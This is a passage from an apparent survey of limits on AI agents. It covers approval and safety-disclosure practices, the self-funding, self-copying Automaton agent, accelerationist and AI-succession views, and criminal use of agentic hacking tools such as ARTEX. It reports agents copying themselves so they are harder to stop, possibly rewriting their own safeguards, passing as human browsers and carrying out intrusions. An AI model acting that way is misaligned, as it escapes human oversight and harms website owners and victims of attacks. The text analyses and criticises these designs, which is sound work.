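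Staufer and colleagues graded autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat agents usually fell between levels 1 and 3, below browser agents. Business agents were at level 1 or 2 while someone was designing them and between levels 3 and 5 once they were running. They classed Manus as a chat agent, which is a reason to treat "fully autonomous" as advertising rather than a measurement.

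Approval practices varied widely even among well-known products:

| Agent | When it asks | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Before running commands or editing files | When the user turns on auto-approve mode |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Before sensitive actions such as paying at a checkout | During ordinary work in its virtual computer |
| Breeze (HubSpot) | Before actions, by default | When an event triggers it and the business has allowed it to proceed |
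| Comet (Perplexity) | No approval steps documented | Throughout a task, once the user has started it |

Safety testing was mostly undocumented. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23. They could document outside tests for only three agents, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just its underlying model, for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Those four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none came from a startup whose main product is a scaffold around other companies' models.

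A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) had already found plenty of published information about what agents could do but little about how developers managed the risks.

But a safeguard may exist even if its field is blank. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. They ran no tests of their own. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies replied substantively. Business agents had the most blanks, with 66% of their safety fields empty compared with 44% for chat agents, although business customers are the most likely to insist on controls. Suppliers may well show those customers unpublished documents.

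Manus illustrates the difference. It tied with a product from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, for the least safety information, with only one of eight fields filled. That field was presumably the one for known incidents, since Manus was among the agents with a reported incident or security concern. If so, the sandboxing field was empty, even though Manus works in virtual computers and says it has created 80 million of them. This is probably because Staufer and colleagues wanted details of containment beyond the general infrastructure for agents hosted in the cloud. Manus evidently had at least one important limit that its entry did not show. The company may also have tested the agent carefully and published nothing, or it may have done little testing.

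The findings are therefore good evidence that startups have little commercial reason to publish safety tests, but much weaker evidence about how many run them. The sample also favours large companies and popular products, so smaller startups could be better or worse.

### The limits that survive competition

Startups tend to keep limits that don't interrupt the user. A virtual computer, for example, protects the company's servers and the user's own machine from the agent's mistakes. It can also replace approval steps, because an agent that can damage only a disposable computer has less need to ask first. Anthropic makes this argument for Claude Code's sandbox, saying that it reduces the number of permission prompts. Competition on autonomy can therefore encourage some kinds of restriction. Stop buttons are common for a similar reason, since users can ignore them unless they are worried.

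Companies are less likely to keep limits that interrupt the user or mainly protect strangers. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Developers of only seven agents published stable identifiers that let websites recognise the agent, and six agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. The company behind Browser Use, the tool that Manus adopted, advertises that its own agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Identifying the agent as an AI would help the website's owner, but it might get the customer's agent blocked.

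The virtual computer contains mistakes only while the work stays inside it. Manus already has a Chrome extension that lets it act on web pages. In its September 2026 announcement, the company promised that the agent would "interact more directly with the world around you" and "act more proactively on your behalf". Messages, bookings and purchases affect other people even when the agent makes them from a virtual computer. An agent that starts work on its own also acts without a request from the user, which is the only approval a fully delegated task has.

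## Automaton: a startup's self-funding, self-copying agent

Manus has customers who pay for it and choose its tasks. In February 2026 Sigil Wen, a Canadian AI engineer, released an open-source agent designed to run without such customers. An automaton is meant to find its own work, pay for its servers from what it earns, and start copies of itself when it has money to spare. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's published description, promises "No human operator required". Wen's Conway was a startup only in a loose sense, since it had announced neither funding nor a corporate entity, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him.

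### How an automaton works

To start an automaton, a person, whom the project calls its creator, downloads the program, chooses a name and writes a founding instruction called the "genesis prompt". The program then generates a wallet on Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency network. A wallet is essentially a secret key that lets whoever holds it spend the money, so the agent needs no bank account or proof of identity. The agent also uses the wallet to sign in to Conway Cloud, a service that rents it a virtual computer and access to language models.

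Automatons pay in stablecoins (cryptocurrency tokens that track the dollar) using a recent standard called x402. The standard uses the web's code for "payment required", number 402, which has existed for almost three decades but was rarely used. A server answers a request with that code and a price, the agent's software signs a payment, and the server delivers what was requested, without anyone typing in a card number.

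The agent then runs in the usual loop between scaffold and model. Like OpenClaw, it has scheduled tasks and a SOUL.md file in which it describes itself. It also sees its balance on every turn, and this determines which of four tiers it is in. In the normal tier it uses a frontier model. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. In the critical tier it uses a model as little as possible while "seeking any path to revenue", and at zero it stops. Oddly, this means the agent has a weaker model to reason with when it is under financial pressure.

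An automaton can edit its own source code, install tools and change its schedule while running. The software logs every change, limits how often the automaton can make them, and blocks edits to a few protected files. An automaton that does well can rent another virtual computer, fund a new wallet, write a genesis prompt for a child automaton and start the child. A person therefore writes the goal only for the first generation. The copy consists of the scaffold, some text and the wallet. The language model stays on the model owner's servers, and parent and child both pay to use it.

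The protected files contain three ranked laws, which every child inherits:

- The first forbids harming people, deceiving or stealing from them, and breaking into computer systems. It tells the agent not to act when it is unsure, and it overrides survival.
- The second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work, without spam or scams, and to "accept death" before breaking the first law.
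- The third forbids the agent to deny what it is or misrepresent its actions. It gives the creator full audit rights, but tells the agent to guard its reasoning and strategy against manipulation by strangers.

So an automaton does have some limits, and its creator can read everything it did. What it lacks is an approval step.

### Why Wen built it

In his manifesto for what he calls Web 4.0, Wen argues that AI is held back by a lack of permission rather than a lack of intelligence. The project's description gives the example that the most intelligent system ever built cannot buy a $5 server. In the interview, Wen said that every meaningful action by an AI still required a person to hand over credentials or authorise a payment. He expects agents to eventually outnumber people as models become cheaper to run, a view that has much in common with accelerationism. He also called the project an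 experiment and compared it to the Game of Life, John Conway's mathematical game in which a few simple rules produce complicated patterns.

There is also a commercial reason to build such agents. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned post on the cryptocurrency exchange's feed, describes the agent's code as open but Conway Cloud as a closed, commercial product. If that is right, Conway charges automatons for what they use, whether the money comes from the automatons' customers or their creators. Each copy would then bring Conway more revenue, even if the copy never earned enough to cover its own costs.

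In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to divide the money that self-copying agents earn. Each copy can keep everything it earns, all the copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each copy can pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the two versions that pay the developer to appear first. Automaton gives each copy its own wallet, but its developer also sells the servers, so it doesn't need a tax to earn money from the copies.

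Copying also has a business use. Qu and colleagues point out that a deployed agent often fails because a platform suspends its account or changes its rules, and that an agent with copies elsewhere can keep running. The copies make the agent more reliable for its developer but also harder for anyone else to stop.

Wen does not seem to have been making money in February. He said he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. Somebody also issued a cryptocurrency token around the project. The news service PANews, in a report republished by the exchange MEXC, wrote that the token was said to pass part of its trading fees to Wen, and that his indirect interactions with it excited buyers further. The claim about fees is weak evidence about his motives, since anyone can issue a token and say who benefits.

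### Sovereign on rented machines

In practice, an automaton rents almost everything it uses, although the project calls it "sovereign" and imagines it owning the machine it runs on. The models on offer in February included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, whose owners can refuse to serve it. Conway can shut down its virtual computer. According to the OKX post, requests to the models also pass through a Conway server, which holds the access keys. If so, a thousand automatons with separate wallets could all depend on a few accounts in Conway's name.

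Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter enthusiastic about the idea, calls Wen's work "an economic wrapper" around existing AI systems. That seems fair, since Automaton is a scaffold with a wallet. It was also the cheapest of the three kinds of building. The licence lets anyone rewrite Automaton to use an open-weight model on another company's servers, but they would have to replace Conway Cloud's services.

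Conway Cloud does remove one real obstacle to self-copying by not requiring identity checks. An agent signs in with a wallet that it made itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites work by Pan and colleagues in which existing models made live, separate copies of themselves on the same machine. Spreading to other machines is harder. In another study that the survey cites, models managed many of the individual steps, such as starting rented servers, but could not complete the whole process and had particular trouble with identity checks. An automaton that copies itself on Conway Cloud has therefore demonstrated less ability than a model that got past an ordinary hosting company's sign-up process.

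### Did any automaton pay its own way?

Qu and colleagues give a simple test of whether an agent supports itself. Over a day or a week, its expected revenue must at least equal its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are, in order, running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

Going by two figures in their paper, an automaton might just break even. The developer of MiniMax M2.5, an inexpensive model, reports that the model can run continuously for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. One person reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, which would leave $32 for all other expenses. But both figures come from people with something to promote, and 2,000 posts earning ten cents each look a lot like the spam that Automaton's second law forbids.

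Until recently, agents could not do better-paid work. Qu and colleagues report that leading agents such as Manus successfully completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance work. Models have improved since then, and an automaton would need to be good at only one kind of profitable task.

Wen's manifesto claimed that the first automaton was already running and earning. In the interview he said thousands of them were checking GitHub for updates, but he was vague about which ways of making money worked, saying that successful agents, like human traders, had no reason to reveal their methods. Checking for updates shows only that a program is running. Survival doesn't show that an agent is earning either, because its creator can add money with a command included in the software. Wen may have recovered some of the server costs from the agents' payments,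 but his credit card bills suggest that people were still paying for a good part of the experiment.

The most detailed account attributed to a running copy is *Surviving as an AI Agent*, which Tiphis posted on a site for programmers. It is written in the voice of an automaton called Fortune Cat, which, according to the post, had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and had $7.61 left. The post lists "revenue models that actually work", starting with writing technical articles for tips, but gives no figure for earnings. It ends by asking for tips, so whoever wrote it had a reason to make the struggle sound dramatic. The claim that an agent wrote it is also open to doubt.

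Fortune Cat also claimed to have started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. If this is true, the copying function worked. But the post describes the children as short-lived workers for particular tasks, which falls short of a successful parent starting a line of independent descendants.

A brief search found no independent record of any automaton covering its own costs or making copies that covered theirs, though one may exist. A public ledger records payments to these wallets, so Wen could make his claim much easier to check by publishing the addresses of agents he considers self-supporting.

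Qu and colleagues divide the path to a fully "self-sovereign" agent into four levels. Automaton has code for all four, but there is little evidence that it has succeeded beyond the first.

| Level | What the agent must achieve | Evidence for Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks while a sponsor pays | Public code and copies in use |
| Self-funded | Earns at least what it costs to run | Wen's claims, without figures |
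| Persistent through copying | Starts copies faster than others can shut them down | One unverified account of 371 copies, all stopped |
| Fully self-sovereign | Also adapts its code and strategy as conditions change | A self-editing function, with no published results |

They concluded in April 2026 that no agent had reached the highest level. This might not discourage Wen, because he expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well, as startups do.

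It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the project. A May 2026 copy of SourcePulse's directory entry, *automaton by Conway-Research*, listed 4,524 GitHub stars three months after the release. OpenClaw gained more than 40 times as many in about the same time.

### Other programs that copy themselves

Before Wen built Automaton, Spore.fun had already, in 2024, let agents with their own cryptocurrency reproduce and compete in a shared environment. Qu and colleagues found that most agents of this kind relied on a single source of income, usually issuing meme-coins, tokens that people buy as a joke or a bet. Such an agent can make money without doing anything useful, because speculators like the idea of it. On paper, Automaton sets a harder test because its agents have to sell honest work, but the token that appeared around it attracted the same kind of buyer.

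In September 2026, *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* claimed that its system, EternalSeedBox, was the first self-replicating economic agent to acquire infrastructure through a commercial market. EternalSeedBox uses Bitcoin to rent a server from an outside marketplace for each new instance. Seven months earlier, Wen had called Automaton the first AI to earn its living and replicate. The two claims could both be true, because automatons rent from Conway's own cloud, while EternalSeedBox rents from outside sellers. Renting from outside sellers is closer to what independence would require.

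The same paper describes a much older experiment, Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory and competed for space and processor time. Parasitic programs appeared, although nobody had designed them.

### Survival pressure and the three laws

According to Automaton's description, "selection pressure decides which lineages survive", but that pressure could favour dishonest agents. Suppose 99 automatons obey the laws and earn just enough to keep going, while one cheats its customers and earns enough for its lineage to double every month. After seven months there would be 128 cheats and 99 honest agents. This invented example assumes that cheating is profitable and that nobody shuts the cheats down. It could happen without any agent abandoning the laws under pressure, if one started with a lax reading of them and passed it on to its copies.

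*Position*, an analysis by the AI safety group COAI Research, focuses on the pressure within each agent. In the critical tier, the agent is looking for any revenue, but the laws forbid dishonest revenue, so it has to obey them when breaking them would help it most. It also has to interpret for itself words in the laws like "harm" and "genuine value". An automaton with 40 cents left might publish hundreds of nearly identical articles and count them as valuable content.

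COAI Research also doubts that the protected files are much of a safeguard. The agent's own software enforces the laws, and the agent can rewrite most of that software. It could give itself tools for getting around the laws without changing their text. COAI Research calls for outside controls, such as monitoring and approval steps for irreversible actions.

This argument is based on the published design and on general research into self-preservation in AI systems, not on a test of a running automaton. A language model's balance may affect its behavior only as far as its instructions make it, and these instructions explicitly put avoiding harm above survival. Claude or GPT would probably also refuse to commit some frauds whatever the genesis prompt said. Someone could test the effect of the balance by running many copies with different balances and counting how often each group broke the laws.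 Until then, the point about enforcement is more convincing, because it depends on how the software works and not on how a model behaves when its balance is low. COAI Research itself thinks current versions probably can't do serious harm.

Defenders of such agents can argue that customers will abandon the ones that cheat, but COAI Research says this works only while the customers are people. If agents mostly traded with one another on services like Conway Cloud, they would profit from whatever other agents paid for. That is still far off if Fortune Cat, which was hoping for tips from human readers, is at all typical.

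### Buterin's objections

On 19 February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied to Wen's announcement with "Bro, this is wrong," ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports. He objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that the longer human values take to affect an AI's decisions, the greater the risk that it pursues the wrong objective. Buterin also thought that, for now, the result was "slop" instead of solutions to people's problems. An agent that writes articles about how agents can survive, to pay for its own operation, seems a good example.

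Buterin also argued that the project undermined decentralisation by relying on big technology companies' infrastructure, according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. The list of models on Conway Cloud supports this claim. His most serious warning was that the harm from such a design could become irreversible once AI is powerful enough.

These last two objections conflict. An automaton that ran an open-weight model on scattered servers would no longer depend on a few large companies, but it would also be much harder to stop if it did something terrible. For anyone mainly worried about irreversible harm, the dependence that Buterin criticised is an advantage.

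Wen's interview came out on the same day as Buterin's post. The summary doesn't mention Buterin, but it includes Wen's argument that openness makes the project safer. He reasoned that agents like this are coming anyway, so it is better to build them where a community can watch than in private. Publishing the code let COAI Research find weaknesses in it. But outsiders cannot inspect Conway Cloud if it is closed, and under the third law, each automaton must guard its strategy from strangers. Once an automaton has rewritten its own code, the public version no longer shows exactly what is running, and only its creator has a right to see the changes.

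## Accelerationists and people who want AI to succeed humanity

Wen built Automaton partly because he thought AI lacked permission to act. Others hold stronger versions of that belief but disagree about who should benefit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance faster because he thinks it is good for people. The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, value the growth of intelligence, whether or not it is human. A few researchers, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, think it may be right for AI to replace humanity.

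### Faster technology for people's sake

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest investors in technology startups. In October 2023 he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) describes it as mostly a statement of faith in technology and dislike of regulation. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote. TechRadar quotes his examples of deaths that AI could prevent, including those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He considers it "a form of murder" when people die because somebody stopped such an AI from existing.

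He describes a future full of people. Jones (2023) quotes him as predicting that the population could easily grow to 50 billion and then spread to other planets, and as saying "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us."

His best point is that nobody sees the victims of a delay. If AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, each year of delay means a million more deaths. The same arithmetic can also favour delay. With about eight billion people alive, a one in 8,000 (0.0125%) chance of everyone dying is equivalent to a million deaths. A year of extra testing would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, and a delay doesn't reduce it at all if less careful developers carry on. So the disagreement is mainly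 about how dangerous AI is and whether waiting helps.

Restricting an agent also doesn't have to slow down research. A laboratory can keep an AI in a sandbox while it searches for cancer drugs, and may find them just as soon. Anyone who wants AI to work for people has a good reason to keep a way to shut it off.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who would later object to Automaton, answered Andreessen in November 2023 in an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has mostly done great good and that delaying it usually does harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth. He therefore proposed choosing which technologies to speed up and giving priority to those that help defenders more than attackers. He called this d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive" but also for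 "decentralised" and "democratic". His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software with fewer security holes.

Better defences would make an unrestricted agent less dangerous without anyone having to find or persuade its builder, and they work even if the builder doesn't care about punishment. An agent that can break into a thousand hospitals this year might get into only a few once the hospitals have replaced their software.

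However, it is often hard to tell a defensive technology from an offensive one. A program that finds security holes helps whoever uses it first, and an attacker needs only one machine that its owner forgot to update. Defences designed for human attackers may also fail against an agent much cleverer than their designers. Buterin seems to accept that defences may not be enough, because in January 2025 he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time, as a fallback.

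### Intelligence for its own sake

In May 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and quantum computing researcher, announced effective accelerationism on Twitter under the name Beff Jezos. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that several people replied by asking what it was. In a 2023 conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us, Verdon recalled that he and his friends had bonded on Twitter by mocking effective altruists, AI safety and what he called "the hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control others' lives.

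Two months after the announcement, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous founder, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from physics, claiming that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that the universe "exponentially favors" futures where this happens on a larger scale. They treat life, evolution and intelligence as increasingly effective ways of capturing energy, and capitalism as another form of intelligence. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. They also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

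The "exponentially" has some basis in a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In a simple form, it says

P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^σ

where σ is the entropy the process produces, in natural units. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse, which helps explain why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves. But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse. It doesn't show that a future full of data centres is more likely than a future full of forests, and it certainly doesn't show that one would be better.

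A reader made the moral objection in a comment below the *Notes*, imagining a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. Even if physics favours an outcome, people still need a reason to want it, and if the outcome is certain, they don't need a movement to bring it about.

Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Regulators see only part of what happens in a society, receive information that gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy, and have to rely on simple models of a complicated world. Thousands of people trying different things will find uses for a technology that no planner would have thought of. They support this with Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, in which a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more between its members. They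 therefore want to keep as much variety as possible and regulate little.

That is a strong argument for letting many companies try many products when the rest of the population can survive the failures, since selection works by letting bad attempts fail. When a bad restaurant closes, its customers go elsewhere, but an agent capable of mass harm might do irreparable damage the first time it fails. More variety also makes the worst attempt worse. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises e/acc for its "blind faith in markets" and accuses its supporters of wanting to manage new technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. A more serious objection than the system's age is that buyers can prefer an agent that saves them money even when it costs strangers more than it saves, as in the approval-step example for startups.

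In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord also say that nobody needs to worry about creating "zombie" machines, which are intelligent but feel nothing, because they think conscious ones would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this beyond their general theory. If consciousness doesn't help a machine compete, their programme could lead to a universe full of industry with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

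### AI as humanity's successor

The idea that machines should succeed humanity is much older than e/acc. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called future robots our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. He later argued that humans should give these robots every advantage and step aside once humans had nothing left to contribute. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted a war between "cosmists", who would build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction, and "terrans", who would fight to stop them. De Garis expected the war to kill billions of people, but he still counted himself a cosmist.

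Sutton is the best-known living scientist to defend a version of this view. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
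2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four, but the last is open to doubt. The cleverest people don't run most countries, and courts and armies have power over individuals much brighter than their officials. A much larger gap in intelligence may have a different effect, as it has between humans and other apes. Sutton's conclusion also doesn't require AI to replace humans, since humans who had used AI to improve themselves would satisfy it.

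Succession could be inevitable and still be bad, so Sutton needs a separate argument for welcoming it. He sees a great transition from beings that reproduce without understanding how they work to beings that can design their successors. He said people can choose to regard those successors as their offspring and be proud of them. He also thinks the world's present state is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

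Patel replied that kinship guarantees nothing, since Nazis were human too and few people would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He compared AI with children, whose parents don't plan their careers but do try to teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but he agreed in part and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". An enthusiast who released an agent that nobody could stop would violate that condition by imposing succession on everyone else.

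Sutton has another argument that applies more directly to limits on agents. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If an agent were a person, giving somebody else control of its off switch would be a serious matter. But nobody knows whether any current agent has interests of its own, and societies also restrict people without enslaving them, such as when they require trainee surgeons to work under supervision.

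None of this makes Sutton hostile to humanity. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called for "decentralized cooperation" in place of control based on fear or safety. When an investor later asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company succeeded, he said he didn't think that was true at all.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast called The Trajectory, cares more about which successor we get. *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* is about, in his words, "how we should define and create a worthy successor". He would call a machine worthy only if it were so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. He has also called for international governance of advanced AI, because a race between companies could easily produce an unworthy successor. People who agree with him have a reason to keep AI under control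 for now, perhaps for a long time.

### How many researchers agree

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. The closest surveys ask how fast AI should develop, but someone may want faster progress to cure diseases and still be horrified by the idea of AI replacing us.

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covered 2,778 researchers in 2023. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that about 35% favoured slower progress, a similar share favoured faster progress, and 27% were happy with the current pace. But 15.6% wanted AI to develop "much faster", three times as many as wanted it "much slower".

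Opinion may have shifted since. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop included in the count. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about nine points, and the poll asked about different things from the earlier survey, so the two can't establish a trend.

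### What the believers have built

If these beliefs led directly to unrestricted agents, their best-known defenders should have built some. Mostly they have built other things.

| Person | What they have built or backed |
|---|---|
| Andreessen | Investments in AI companies, including the open-weight developer Mistral, and campaigns against AI regulation |
| Verdon | Extropic, a startup that designs energy-saving chips for AI |
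| Moravec | Research robots and Seegrid, a maker of driverless warehouse vehicles |
| De Garis | Experimental hardware for an artificial brain, which he meant to put in a robot kitten |
| Sutton | Reinforcement learning methods and Oak Lab, a research company |
| Faggella | A podcast and essays |

Sutton has come closest. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s* reports that in 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, a startup trying to build human-level AI. In 2026 he left to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans continuously on 20 watts. Javed says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that this is impossible with current technology but could become possible in five to ten years.

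Such an agent would be unusually hard to restrict. Developers now test a model, freeze its parameters and release it, so customers use the same model that was tested. An agent that kept learning might stop refusing harmful requests a month after passing every test. If it ran on 20 watts, it wouldn't need a data centre, so shutting data centres down wouldn't stop it. But Oak Lab hasn't built the agent yet and plans to start with a small team, and Sutton hasn't proposed running it without limits.

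Sutton's belief in succession may have little to do with his choice of work. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he told an audience philosophy was just a hobby and he spent his days programming. In 2003, when he thought he was dying of cancer, he took a job in Alberta and continued the same research. Asked about this in 2026, he said he had probably continued out of habit.

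Wen is therefore the clearest case of someone who acted on accelerationist views by building an agent, and even he had a cloud service to sell. The table may miss others, because an engineer who builds an agent without writing essays or giving interviews can stay anonymous.

Believers who control a large company don't necessarily remove the limits on its agents either. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Google's co-founder Larry Page arguing at a party that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Google still became one of the few companies to publish safety evaluations of its agents. Page was only one influence on the company, and its customers, lawyers and thousands of employees also shaped what it did.

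### Building an agent or loosening the limits

Believers can also try to change what other developers do. Verdon has described this as a mission he pursues alongside his company. In a talk transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he said "memes are upstream of capital and technology", meaning culture determines what people buy, vote for and build. The investor Joe Lonsdale calls e/acc a cultural counterforce to people who want to slow AI down. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter name, and 404 Media noted that his manifesto links to two of the movement's anonymous leaders.

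Andreessen's firm, a16z, also has money and political contacts. In 2024 it campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. The governor vetoed the bill. In August 2025 a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments that backs candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. A former a16z partner, Sriram Krishnan, was by then a White House AI adviser.

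It is much harder to say how much difference this made. OpenAI, Google and Meta also objected to SB 1047, so the governor might have vetoed it without a16z's help. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, but the Republican platform had promised this before Andreessen publicly endorsed him. The campaigns have also failed at times. a16z supported a proposed ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025.

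The firm's motives are mixed too. An investor with large stakes in AI companies would probably oppose expensive regulation even without ideological reasons. Andreessen may sincerely believe that delay kills people, but his lobbying doesn't prove it, because his investments also give him a reason to oppose regulation.

Still, there is much stronger evidence that believers influence the limits other people set than that they build unrestricted agents themselves. Verdon, Andreessen and Sutton have all argued publicly against restraint, and Andreessen has paid for campaigns against it. Their influence could reach well beyond the firms they know. Andreessen has argued that open-source AI should spread freely, and Mistral has published open-weight models. This could increase the number of people able to build an unrestricted agent, even if neither he nor Mistral wants one.

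## Criminals: ARTEX, exploit_agent and other automated hacking tools

Criminals have done much more than accelerationists to get around limits on AI, though they have argued against them less. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that somebody it called GTG-2002 had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The thief threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. They used Claude to help with the break-ins and to help decide which files to take, how much each victim could afford and how to word the threats. Anthropic closed the accounts and said that attacks like these would otherwise have needed a team.

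By 2026 some criminals were leaving more of the decisions to the software. In July Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on an operator whose agent chose its own targets. The choice of target affects how much money a criminal can expect and which police force might investigate. In September Google described attackers who took over a cloud system and then used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, this took them less than six hours. CyberInsider reports that the motive was money.

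### Who wrote ARTEX, and why

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Much of this work is repetitive, so testers have good reason to automate it. ARTEX automates it with a team of agents. As the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains, the user types a goal in plain language, and the agents turn it into commands and run them with little further help. ARTEX is a scaffold with no model of its own, so users connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or another model.

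A developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in late July 2026. The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). Autumn-27 had already written ScopeSentry, a popular Chinese program for finding and scanning an organisation's computers. On 3 September, ARTEX won a competition of about 150 teams held by the technology company Baidu, according to Realtid's Swedish report *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*.

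Lianhe Zaobao's *被用来网攻韩国银行后 中国开发者将ARTEX转为闭源* reported that the developer later said ARTEX was for learning, research and testing systems with their owners' permission. The earlier program and the public competition support that claim, because someone writing a tool for criminals would have had little reason to seek attention from the industry. The statement itself is weaker evidence, because anyone whose program had just been used to rob a bank would probably say something similar.

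The last public version of ARTEX came out on 24 September, and three days later somebody began using it to attack a South Korean bank. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike publicly linked the tool to a series of such attacks. The next day the developer announced that there would be no more public versions or maintenance. The GitHub page also came down. According to Goh's Reuters report, *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*, the developer opposed illegal use of the software and accepted no responsibility for it.

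Copies, translations and renamed versions continued to circulate, and their users can still connect them to newer models. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that in November a Chinese security company, ThreatBook, claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a version called ARTEX Pro. A weaker source, Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), says ThreatBook described the original as a personal project by one of its engineers. ThreatBook presumably wants to sell to testers, and Microsoft does not link it to any attack, but the FBI lists the commercial version among the ways attackers can still get the tool.

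### The bank attacks and the number of users

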